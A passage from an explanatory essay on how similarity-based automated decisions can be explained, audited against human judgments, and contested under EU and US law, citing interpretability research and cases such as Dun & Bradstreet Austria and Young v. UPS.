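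The 880 stable decisions could still be wrong. If none of the measures includes the reason for a missed payment, the bank may refuse the applicant who was in hospital whichever one it uses. The figure of 120 also depends on the list of alternatives, because adding a fourth measure can raise it but never lower it. Deciding which measures are defensible is a value judgment too, and a bank that wanted a reassuring figure could choose three almost identical to its own. Banks should therefore have to publish the list, with reasons, before running the test.

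### Tracing a score back to the inputs

The last method splits a single similarity score into contributions from parts of the two inputs. It is easiest to see with a model that builds a letter's embedding by adding up one pair of numbers per word. Suppose "card" is (2, 0), "cheque" is (1, 0) and "furious" is (0, 3). One customer is furious about a card, so her letter is at (2, 3). Another is furious about a cheque, and his is at (1, 3). Their dot product is 2 × 1 + 3 × 3 = 11, which splits like this:

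| | cheque | furious |
|---|---|---|
| **card** | 2 | 0 |
| **furious** | 0 | 9 |

Nine of the 11 points come from tone and two from the subject. Each contribution belongs to a pair of words, because a word in one letter raises the score only if the other letter contains a match.

Deep networks combine their inputs in more complex ways than simple addition. *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models* (Eberle, Büttner and colleagues, 2020) introduced BiLRP, a method that works backwards through the network from the similarity score. At each layer it divides the score among pairs of units, one from each input, according to how much each pair contributed to the layer above. The auditor then sees the two images with lines joining the patches that made them similar. For some networks, the contributions provably add up to the original score.

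Eberle and colleagues tested BiLRP on a task where they knew the answer. They trained a network to count matching digits in two six-digit sequences, and BiLRP identified the matching pairs more accurately than three simpler methods did. The results on photographs were sometimes surprising. For example, a network's similarity score for two pictures of large animals came mainly from a small white calf at the edge of one of them.

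Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, used BiLRP on a more serious case, the detection of Covid-19 from chest X-rays. They trained a program on embeddings from PubMedCLIP, a model for medical images. Its accuracy, averaged over patients with and without the disease, was 88.6%. But the X-rays came from two collections, and in the more varied one the program wrongly flagged 40% of the patients who did not have Covid-19. BiLRP showed that PubMedCLIP's similarity between X-rays of infected patients came from writing on both images. An auditor who changed one medical feature at a time would probably not have tried erasing the writing, and so would have missed its effect.

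A map of matching patches is less useful for long texts, where an important idea may be spread over several sentences. Some researchers instead break an embedding into features that people can name. They train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that represents each embedding as a combination of a few features from a list of thousands. A language model then reads the texts in which a feature is most active and writes a short description of that feature.

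In *Decoding Dense Embeddings*, Park, Kim and Ko (2025) gave people a query, two passages and descriptions of their active features, and asked which passage the search tool had ranked higher. People answered correctly 90 to 94% of the time, although some of that accuracy may have come from reading the passages. The features also don't capture all the information in the embeddings. When Park and colleagues rebuilt the embeddings from 32 active features each, a standard measure of search quality fell to 80% of its original value. With 128 features it was 90%, but the individual features were harder to interpret.

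In *Xetrieval*, Cai, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested whether the named features affect the score. They identified the features a query and a document shared, removed them from the document's embedding and measured the similarity again. The similarity fell on all seven datasets, and on average it fell more than when they removed the same number of features chosen by an earlier method. For a question about Karl Marx's account of profit, the earlier method explained the match with "Detailed explanations of concepts", while Xetrieval's features included "Surplus value and capitalist profit". Xetrieval requires access to the embeddings, so auditors can't use it on a commercial service that returns only a ranking.

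A convincing description is weak evidence that the encoder uses the feature. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026) built partly random autoencoders. These scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones, and did equally well when researchers used the features to edit a model's behaviour. In an artificial test with known features, three of four leading designs recovered only 7 to 9% of those features. Cai and colleagues found that descriptions from an untrained autoencoder matched the texts less well than their own, so their features are probably not just noise.

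Opitz and colleagues conclude that no method of explaining similarity is guaranteed to be faithful to the model, and suggest treating each as a separate piece of evidence. If BiLRP suggests that writing on X-rays affects similarity, an auditor can erase the writing and see whether the neighbours change. Even a faithful explanation covers only what is in the inputs, so it can't show that something relevant was never recorded.

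### Accuracy and consistency

An auditor who knows what a measure responds to still has to decide whether it is a good one. Where the outcome is a fact, the obvious test is accuracy, but average accuracy can hide a failure, as it did with the X-ray program. Only someone who knew there were two collections and scored them separately could see the errors.

Accuracy can also depend on conditions that later change. Kauffmann and colleagues studied a program that detects faulty products by comparing their photographs, pixel by pixel, with photographs of good products. When they switched to a better method of shrinking the photographs, the program's score fell from 0.92 to 0.80, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed faults and false alarms. The share of faults it missed rose from 4% to 26%. The measure had relied on fine graininess unrelated to the faults, which the better method smoothed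 away.

They also tried other distance functions in place of the original, which squared each pixel's difference. Using the plain differences made the drop larger, and raising them to the fourth power made it smaller, since that gives more weight to the few pixels that differ a lot. The accuracy on the original photographs did not show these effects.

A good measure should give nearly the same result when something irrelevant changes, such as the wording. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, compared lists of moral considerations written by philosophers and by language models, treating two items as the same if their cosine similarity was above 0.70. Because cosine similarity is sensitive to phrasing, they first rewrote every item in a standard form, so that "Explicitly enumerates the stakeholders affected" became "Does the response consider the stakeholders affected".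 They still warned that two items above the cut-off could differ in detail and two below it could express the same concern, so they had a language model read the items as well.

A similarity measure can be perfectly consistent just by giving every pair the same score. Eberle and colleagues therefore divided the average similarity of neighbouring frames in a video by the average similarity of all frames, including those from other videos. This ratio rose from 2.30 in an early layer of an image network to 4.00 in a late one, apparently because the late layer recognised a moving athlete from frame to frame. But BiLRP showed that in a football clip, much of the similarity came from a stationary corner flag.

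Everyone can agree that the method of shrinking a photograph is irrelevant to whether a product is faulty, but when the cases are people, the parties often disagree about what is irrelevant. A college that thinks family wealth should not matter will want an applicant to be matched with the same cases when her parents' income changes, while a lender may want the matches to change. Both can use the consistency test, but only after each has decided what is irrelevant.

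### Bringing models closer to human judgments

Another possible standard is how well a model's similarities match human judgments. Researchers call this representational alignment, and several groups have tried to measure its benefits or increase it.

Sucholutsky and Griffiths began with a theoretical argument. Suppose a teacher describes a new object to a student only by answering triplet questions, and the two disagree on a share ε of all triplets. The number of answers the student needs then grows in proportion to

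1 / [1 + ε log₂ ε + (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε)]

With no disagreement this equals 1. The student needs about 1.9 times as many answers when ε is 0.1, and about 34 times as many when ε is 0.4. At 0.5 the answers are worthless. Above 0.5 the number falls again, because a student who knows that the answers are usually reversed can reverse them, so partial agreement may be worse than very little agreement.

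They compared 491 image models with more than 425,000 similarity judgments from 1,200 people. The table shows the average accuracy, on three difficult sets of images, of the five models closest to human judgments, the five nearest the average and the five furthest away:

| Images | Most human-like | Average | Least human-like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs that usually fool models | 59.9% | 10.3% | 30.9% |
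| Paintings, toys and statues | 61.6% | 39.2% | 51.3% |
| Black-and-white sketches | 48.1% | 26.9% | 38.1% |

The pattern fits the theory, and it remained across the full set of models after Sucholutsky and Griffiths adjusted for accuracy on ordinary photographs. But all the models in one family, BEiT, had very low alignment with people and learned well from few examples, so that family's design may explain part of the result. Alignment accounted for about 20% of the variation in how well models learned a category from a single example. The link was weaker for pictures of clothing and weaker still for handwritten digits, which looked less like the images used to measure alignment.

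Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, changed the models' similarities directly, which is better evidence of cause. They adjusted one large image model to reproduce people's odd-one-out choices among photographs of 1,854 objects. That model then labelled a much larger collection of triplets, and they trained other models to match its labels. To test the results, they collected new choices from 473 people. The last column shows how often one person agreed with the majority of the others:

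| What the triplets compare | Models before | Models after | One person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadly different categories | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| Items within one category | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| Two items from one category and one from another | 70–94% | up to 93% | 89% |

The largest gains were on broad comparisons. Before training, one model placed lizards near plants and fruit of similar colour and texture, but afterwards it placed them near other animals. The models could score higher than individual people because Muttenthaler and colleagues compared them with the majority's answer, which any one person often rejects. Training also improved accuracy in 32 of 40 tests of learning from one example per category, and raised it by up to 9.5 percentage points on photographs that models usually misclassify.

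For *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) wrote 50 short descriptions of actions, such as "Pick up illegal items at the post office". People rated how moral each action was from 0 to 100 and how similar the actions were to one another. Wynn and colleagues then took similarity scores for the same actions from 16 embedding models and several GPT models, and gave each set of scores to a simple learning program.

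The program repeatedly chose an action from a small selection and received the human rating as a reward. It used the similarity scores to guess the ratings of actions it had not yet tried, so a low rating for one theft should have steered it away from others. After 1,000 choices among 25 of the actions, it chose among the other 25 without further feedback. Programs with more human-like similarity scores earned higher ratings in both stages and chose fewer actions rated below 50.

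The experiment compared existing models, and those with more human-like similarities may also have been better in other ways. Wynn and colleagues also ran more than 2,300 simulations in which they corrupted the similarity scores. Performance fell as the corruption increased, and past some point the program did worse than one that ignored similarity. But they had calculated the uncorrupted scores from the moral ratings themselves, so those scores were almost certain to help. In a control test, they rewarded the program for the number of letters in each description, and human-like similarity was no longer the best guide.

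### Can people's similarity judgments be wrong?

In Wynn and colleagues' experiment, the people who supplied the ratings also defined success. The experiment shows that human-like similarity helps a program learn what people approve of, which is useful for an assistant that has to avoid upsetting its user. It can't show that people are right to approve of those things. If the raters had all considered it acceptable to cheat foreigners, a program with human-like similarities would probably have learned that view faster too.

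The image experiments have a milder version of this problem. Human-like similarity improved accuracy, but accuracy was measured against categories that people had defined, such as "dog" and "truck". Sucholutsky and Griffiths point out that for problems such as predicting how proteins fold, a model should follow the laws of physics instead of human intuition. They also warn that models trained to match people may reproduce or amplify social biases. Muttenthaler and colleagues write that human judgment "is full of flaws" and that perfect agreement with it may not always be desirable.

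Sometimes later facts show that the people who gave the ratings were wrong. The former jurors who rated defendants for Wang and colleagues were right only 62.4% of the time about whether someone would reoffend. A measure that matched their ratings perfectly would reproduce their mistakes. Giving more weight to confident answers would not reliably fix this. One former juror was right 83% of the time when highly confident and 59% when less confident, but another was right 58% of the time when confident and 62% when not confident.

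A judgment about what ought to count, as with the volunteer and the science prizewinner, may have no later fact to check it against. If every loan officer at a bank treats applicants with the same accent as alike, a measure that uses accent will score perfectly on their triplets. More triplets from the same officers will not help a critic who thinks accent should not count.

### When groups of judges disagree

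A high average agreement can also hide disagreement between groups of judges. Suppose 70 judges belong to one group and 30 to another. Judges within each group all give the same answers, but the two groups differ on 20 of 100 triplets. A measure that always follows the majority matches the larger group on all 100 triplets and the smaller group on 80. Its agreement averaged over all the judges is 94%, even though it gives the larger group's answer on every disputed triplet.

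Most of the experiments above can't detect this because they combine different people's judgments. Sucholutsky and Griffiths acknowledge that the combined similarities of a large group may not represent any person in it. Wynn and colleagues' program learned from the averaged scores of English-speaking internet users in the United States.

One of their results suggests that averaging fails when people's judgments have little in common. They repeated the experiment with ten qualities, including honesty and fairness, and human-like similarity helped the program judge unfamiliar actions on nearly all of them. The exception was difficulty, for which they found no statistically significant benefit. They suspect this is because how difficult an action is depends on a person's own abilities, so there is little shared judgment to learn.

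An auditor can report how often a measure agrees with each group and how often the groups agree with each other. In the invented example, she could also publish the 20 triplets on which the groups disagree. If 15 of those involve a choice between similar family wealth and similar exam results, the groups probably disagree about whether wealth should count, and collecting more judgments would not settle that.

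## How can people contest a decision that rests on similarity?

An auditor can run a similarity measure on thousands of cases, but an applicant refused a loan usually knows only her own result. She might object that the bank recorded her information incorrectly, that the past case it relied on differs from hers in a way that matters, or that its measure is wrong for everyone. Each objection requires different information, and courts treat each differently.

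### Three complaints

| Complaint | What she needs to know | How the law deals with it |
|---|---|---|
| The facts recorded about her are wrong | Her own record and where it came from | Someone corrects the record and decides again |
| The past case differs from hers in a way that matters | The facts and outcome of that case, and why it counted as similar | A court distinguishes the case |
| The measure is wrong for everyone | The features, the weights, how the system picks past cases, and how other people fare | A court overrules a precedent, or a legislature changes the law |

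*Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European consumer federation BEUC, cites the legal scholar Margot Kaminski on why these needs differ. Someone with a right to correct errors needs to see them, while someone with a right against discrimination needs to see which factors went into the decision.

With income measured in thousands, the loan applicant who earned £40,000 and whose file showed a missed payment 12 months earlier was closer to B, whom the bank had refused, than to A, whom it had approved. If she actually missed the payment 24 months earlier, the bank can correct its file and run the program again. She would then be closer to A and get the loan. She needs only her own record to make this complaint. A mistake in B's record could also lead the bank to refuse her, but she would have no reason to suspect it and normally no right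 to see a stranger's file.

Suppose instead that her record is accurate, but she missed the payment because she was in hospital, whereas B forgot. In court, her lawyer would argue that B's case was different, and the judge would have to explain why the difference did or did not matter. The bank's program has no column for hospital stays, so only a member of staff can consider her reason. If he accepts it, he should also accept it from other people who were in hospital. The bank then has reason to add the column, so a successful complaint about one comparison can become a complaint about the similarity measure.

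Courts sometimes change the measure of similarity. Until 2018, a US state could make a company collect its sales tax only if the company was physically present there. In *South Dakota v. Wayfair*, the Supreme Court imagined two online furniture sellers, one with a few items in a small South Dakota warehouse and the other with a big warehouse just across the Nebraska border. Under that rule, only the first had to collect South Dakota's tax, however much the second sold there. The court decided that physical presence was the wrong thing to compare and overruled its earlier decision requiring it.

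Legislatures can do the same. In 1976, the Supreme Court held that General Electric could leave pregnancy out of its sickness insurance without discriminating by sex. It reasoned that the plan divided people into pregnant women and everyone else, and that the second group also included women. Two years later, Congress passed the Pregnancy Discrimination Act, which requires employers to treat pregnant women like other workers "similar in their ability or inability to work". But an appeal to a bank normally changes only one decision, even if the applicant objects to the similarity measure itself.

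### The Dun & Bradstreet ruling

In Austria, a mobile phone company relied on an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet when it refused a customer, known in court as CK, a contract costing €10 a month. The agency told CK that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". But the score it sent her indicated very good credit, which made the refusal harder to understand.

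A court in Vienna appointed an expert, who concluded that CK needed at least four things:

- the personal data behind each factor, such as her date of birth and address
- the formula for the score
- the value she received for each factor
- the ranges within which different data received the same value

So that CK could check these, he also wanted the agency to list the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers. She could then have compared herself with other people.

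The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union, required less in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). It held that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people like CK to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied". The explanation must be short and intelligible, so a complex formula is not enough. CK must be able to tell which of her data the agency used. The court added that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

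If a company objects that an explanation would expose trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the disputed material to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. Austria could not keep a law that normally refused access when it would expose a trade secret.

These rights cover decisions made solely by automated means, a category that is broader than it sounds. *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a briefing by the law firm Arthur Cox, describes a 2023 ruling that a credit score itself counts as an automated decision when another company "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to offer someone a contract.

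Telling people how different data would have changed the result can be very revealing. Here are two changes that would have got the loan applicant approved, with income measured in thousands:

- 22 months since her last missed payment instead of 12
- an income below £20,500 instead of £40,000

The first change sounds reasonable, but the second is absurd, since earning less would help her only by moving her further from B. Telling her about the second would show her that the program ignores the direction of a difference. But the bank could truthfully mention only the first, and she would probably wait ten months. She could challenge the measure more effectively if she could ask about changes she chose herself.

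### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds a second right to an explanation. Article 86 covers decisions that an organisation bases on the output of a "high-risk" AI system, in areas such as credit and employment. If such a decision significantly affects someone in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and "the main elements of the decision taken". Unlike the GDPR right, this one can apply when a person makes the final decision. It applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right.

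Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, but it may have little effect yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the main rules for these high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) shows that the Act's general starting date did not move and that Article 86 was not postponed. But the rules that classify a system as high-risk were postponed, so a lender could argue that until they apply, it has no high-risk system to explain.

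Under the amended Act, a system already in use when the postponed rules take effect is covered only if its design later changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. It is unclear whether changing a weight or adding a thousand past cases would count as a significant design change.

Enforcement is also uncertain. Article 86 is not among the obligations that carry fines of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's turnover, according to the amended text in Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*, but national governments must set penalties for any breach of the Act. BEUC wants official guidelines that would let people request an explanation and then use it to support a complaint to the authorities.

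### US rules on refusing credit

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles people to the specific reasons they were refused credit. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, a lender cannot just tell an applicant that her score was too low. It must give the principal reasons, but it need not explain how each one counted against her. For example, it can cite "length of residence" without saying whether she had lived at her address too long or not long enough.

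The official commentary on the regulation offers lenders two ways to pick out the reasons behind a low score. They can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed, or with the average for all applicants. The choice can change the answer:

| | Her points | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 28 | 25 |
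| Payment history | 30 | 33 | 45 |

In this invented example, the applicant falls furthest short on income when compared with people who only just passed, but on payment history when compared with applicants in general. If the lender gives a single reason, that reason depends on the comparison group. A nearest-neighbour classifier does not award points, so a lender using one would need another way to identify reasons. "You resemble someone we refused" would probably be too vague a reason.

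Americans have stronger rights when the underlying facts are wrong. A lender that refuses someone because of a credit report must tell her which agency supplied it. She can then get a free copy and dispute any errors, which the agency must normally investigate within 30 days.

### Do these rights reach the similarity measure?

| | Features | Weights | Past cases used for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
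| GDPR | She can learn which of her data the system used | Partly, through the effect of changing her data | A regulator or court may examine them and decide what she sees |
| Article 86 | Probably, as "main elements" | Unclear | Unclear |
| US credit rules | Only the principal reasons | No | No |

All three can help someone learn something about the measure, but none gives her a right to have the bank use different features or weights. The GDPR prohibits automated decisions based on especially sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin, with some exceptions. It also gives people a right to human review of many automated decisions, but a reviewer who uses the same measure will probably reach the same result.

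An applicant who thinks the measure is wrong for everyone also needs to know how it treats other people, which an explanation of her own case will not show. The AI Act partly meets this need. According to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), companies that register a high-risk system must provide a basic description of the data it uses and its "operating logic". This could help a consumer group find out that a lender compares postcodes, but it probably would not show how much weight the lender gives them.

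### The search for a "similarly situated" person

People can use discrimination law to challenge the choice of features directly, but they often face the same dispute about similarity. In the United States, a worker who believes her employer treated her worse because of her race or sex often looks for a "similarly situated" colleague of another race or sex who was treated better. Her employer then looks for differences between them.

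Jacqueline Lewis, a Black detective in Union City, Georgia, had had a heart attack. When the police department required officers to receive a Taser shock, her doctor advised against it. The city put her on unpaid leave and soon dismissed her. She sued, comparing herself with two white officers who had failed a fitness test and were given 90 days to pass it. In 2019, a federal appeals court ruled that the employees she compared herself with had to be like her "in all material respects" and that these two were not, partly because the city had handled their cases under different policies and years apart from hers. One could also describe all three as officers who could not meet a physical requirement of the job. The court later let her claim go ahead on the evidence as a whole.

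Even when a statute specifies how people must be alike, it doesn't always settle whom to compare. Peggy Young, a UPS driver, was told during her pregnancy not to lift more than 20 pounds, but her job required lifting up to 70. UPS gave lighter work to drivers who had been hurt on the job, but not to those hurt elsewhere. Both groups could be "similar in their ability or inability to work" to Young, so the wording of the Pregnancy Discrimination Act did not determine which group she should be compared with. In 2015, the Supreme Court rejected both sides' readings of the Act and sent the case back to the lower court to consider whether UPS had a strong enough reason for helping so many other drivers but not pregnant ones.

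Another approach is to argue without a comparator. In *Dekker* (1990), the EU's Court of Justice held that refusing to hire a woman because she is pregnant is sex discrimination, even if no man applied for the job. This approach works well when the reason for the refusal is known. It is less useful to a loan applicant who suspects that her race affected the result but can't see how.

Suppose a bank refuses a loan to a Black applicant. She could ask it to search its files for similar applicants of other races, but the bank should not use its own similarity measure for the search. If that measure gives postcode a large weight, the search may miss a white applicant who had the same income and payment history and got a loan, but lives in a different area. She would then lose her best evidence against the use of postcode, the feature she most needs to challenge. An investigator could repeat the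 search without postcode, but the bank could reply that location is a material difference, and somebody would have to decide whether it is.

### Tools that let users change the measure

Some tools let users adjust the measure before they make a decision. Cai, Reif and colleagues (2019), in *Human-Centered Tools for Coping with Imperfect Algorithms During Medical Decision-Making*, built one for pathologists, the doctors who examine tissue for disease. Their program, SMILY, embeds an image of a patient's tissue and finds similar images from past patients, along with the diagnoses. The pathologist can then change what counts as similar in three ways:

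- crop the image, so that the program compares only one part of it
- mark useful results, so that the program searches for more images like them
- move a slider to ask for more or less of a medical feature, such as glands that have fused together

To make a slider, Cai and colleagues took images that pathologists had labelled as showing the feature and others that did not. A simple classifier found the direction v in the embedding space that separated the two sets. If the original image is at q, setting the slider to 0.5 moves the search to a new point:

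q′ = q + 0.5v

The program then returns the images nearest to q′. The encoder stays the same. About 20 labelled images were enough to find a usable direction. Pathologists who rated the results without knowing which came from a slider found the requested feature more prominent in the slider's results 99% of the time.

Twelve pathologists then examined six prostate images on which earlier experts had disagreed. Each used SMILY for three images and an ordinary ranked list of similar images for the other three. They rated both systems from 1 to 7:

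| | SMILY | Ordinary list |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness of the images found | 4.7 | 3.7 |
| Effort required | 2.8 | 3.3 |
| Capability of the system | 6.0 | 4.7 |
| Benevolence of the system | 5.8 | 2.6 |
| Would continue using it | 5.6 | 2.7 |

All these differences were statistically significant, and all 12 pathologists preferred SMILY. However, Cai and colleagues found no significant difference in diagnostic accuracy, and they note that detecting a small one would require a full clinical trial. The pathologists therefore trusted SMILY more without evidence that it made them more accurate.

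The pathologists also used the tools to investigate the similarity measure. When a search returned something surprising, some cropped out the part of the image they suspected and searched again. This helped them judge whether the result was an error or showed something they had missed. With a similar tool, a loan applicant could, for instance, remove postcode from the comparison and check whether her nearest cases changed.

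With an adjustable measure, unlike a fixed one, a doctor who already suspects a particular diagnosis can keep adjusting the search until the results support it. One participant worried about putting too much of their own interpretation into the search. Cai and colleagues suggest that the program could point out adjustments the user has not tried. The sliders also cover only the features somebody has labelled, and many participants asked for more.

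Newer search tools that accept written instructions don't need a fixed list of sliders. But the searches for scientific papers showed that these tools can return good results even when the instruction has little effect on what they find. A person contesting a decision should therefore be able to check whether her change affected the results.

It also matters who controls the tool. The pathologists wanted the right diagnosis, but a loan applicant wants the loan and could move the sliders until the program approved her. It would be better to let her propose a change and have an independent reviewer judge her reason for it. The reviewer could then rerun other people's applications with the same change, since a measure that helps her may hurt someone else.

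### Objections to disclosure

Showing an applicant her nearest past cases could expose other people's private information. Someone who learns that the bank approved a borrower with an income of £41,000 and a missed payment three years ago might recognise a colleague, even without a name. The bank could give ranges, or report averages for a group, as the US sentencing tool JSIN does. But an average gives her no particular case to distinguish from her own. Where the details matter, the Court of Justice's solution seems better, because a regulator or judge can examine the full records and decide what to disclose. The applicant may still need a representative who can see the records, since a judge may not know which differences she would point out.

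Examples can also persuade people without explaining anything. If three of an applicant's five nearest neighbours defaulted and the bank shows her only those three, the refusal will look obvious. Prajescu and Confalonieri (2025), in *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI*, point out that people shown examples have to work out the underlying rule themselves, and that poorly chosen contrasts can confuse them. The bank should therefore show all five neighbours and the closest case with the opposite outcome, and list the differences that affected the result. This would give the applicant material for an argument, although it would not prove that those differences ought to count.

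The third objection is that people will game a measure once they know how it works. If a refund desk treats long complaints more favourably than short ones, guests who find out will write more. But this is mainly a reason to stop comparing length, which has little to do with whether a guest's hot water worked. If borrowers learn that recent missed payments count heavily and start paying on time, the bank has no reason to object. Secrecy is also unfair to people who can't afford an adviser familiar with the system.

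The objection is stronger for fraud detection, where a published list of warning signs would help criminals avoid them. A regulator could inspect the similarity measure in confidence, and a person it wrongly flags could still see and correct her own data. She would find it much harder to argue that the measure is wrong for everyone, so the regulator would have to look for that problem without waiting for a complaint.
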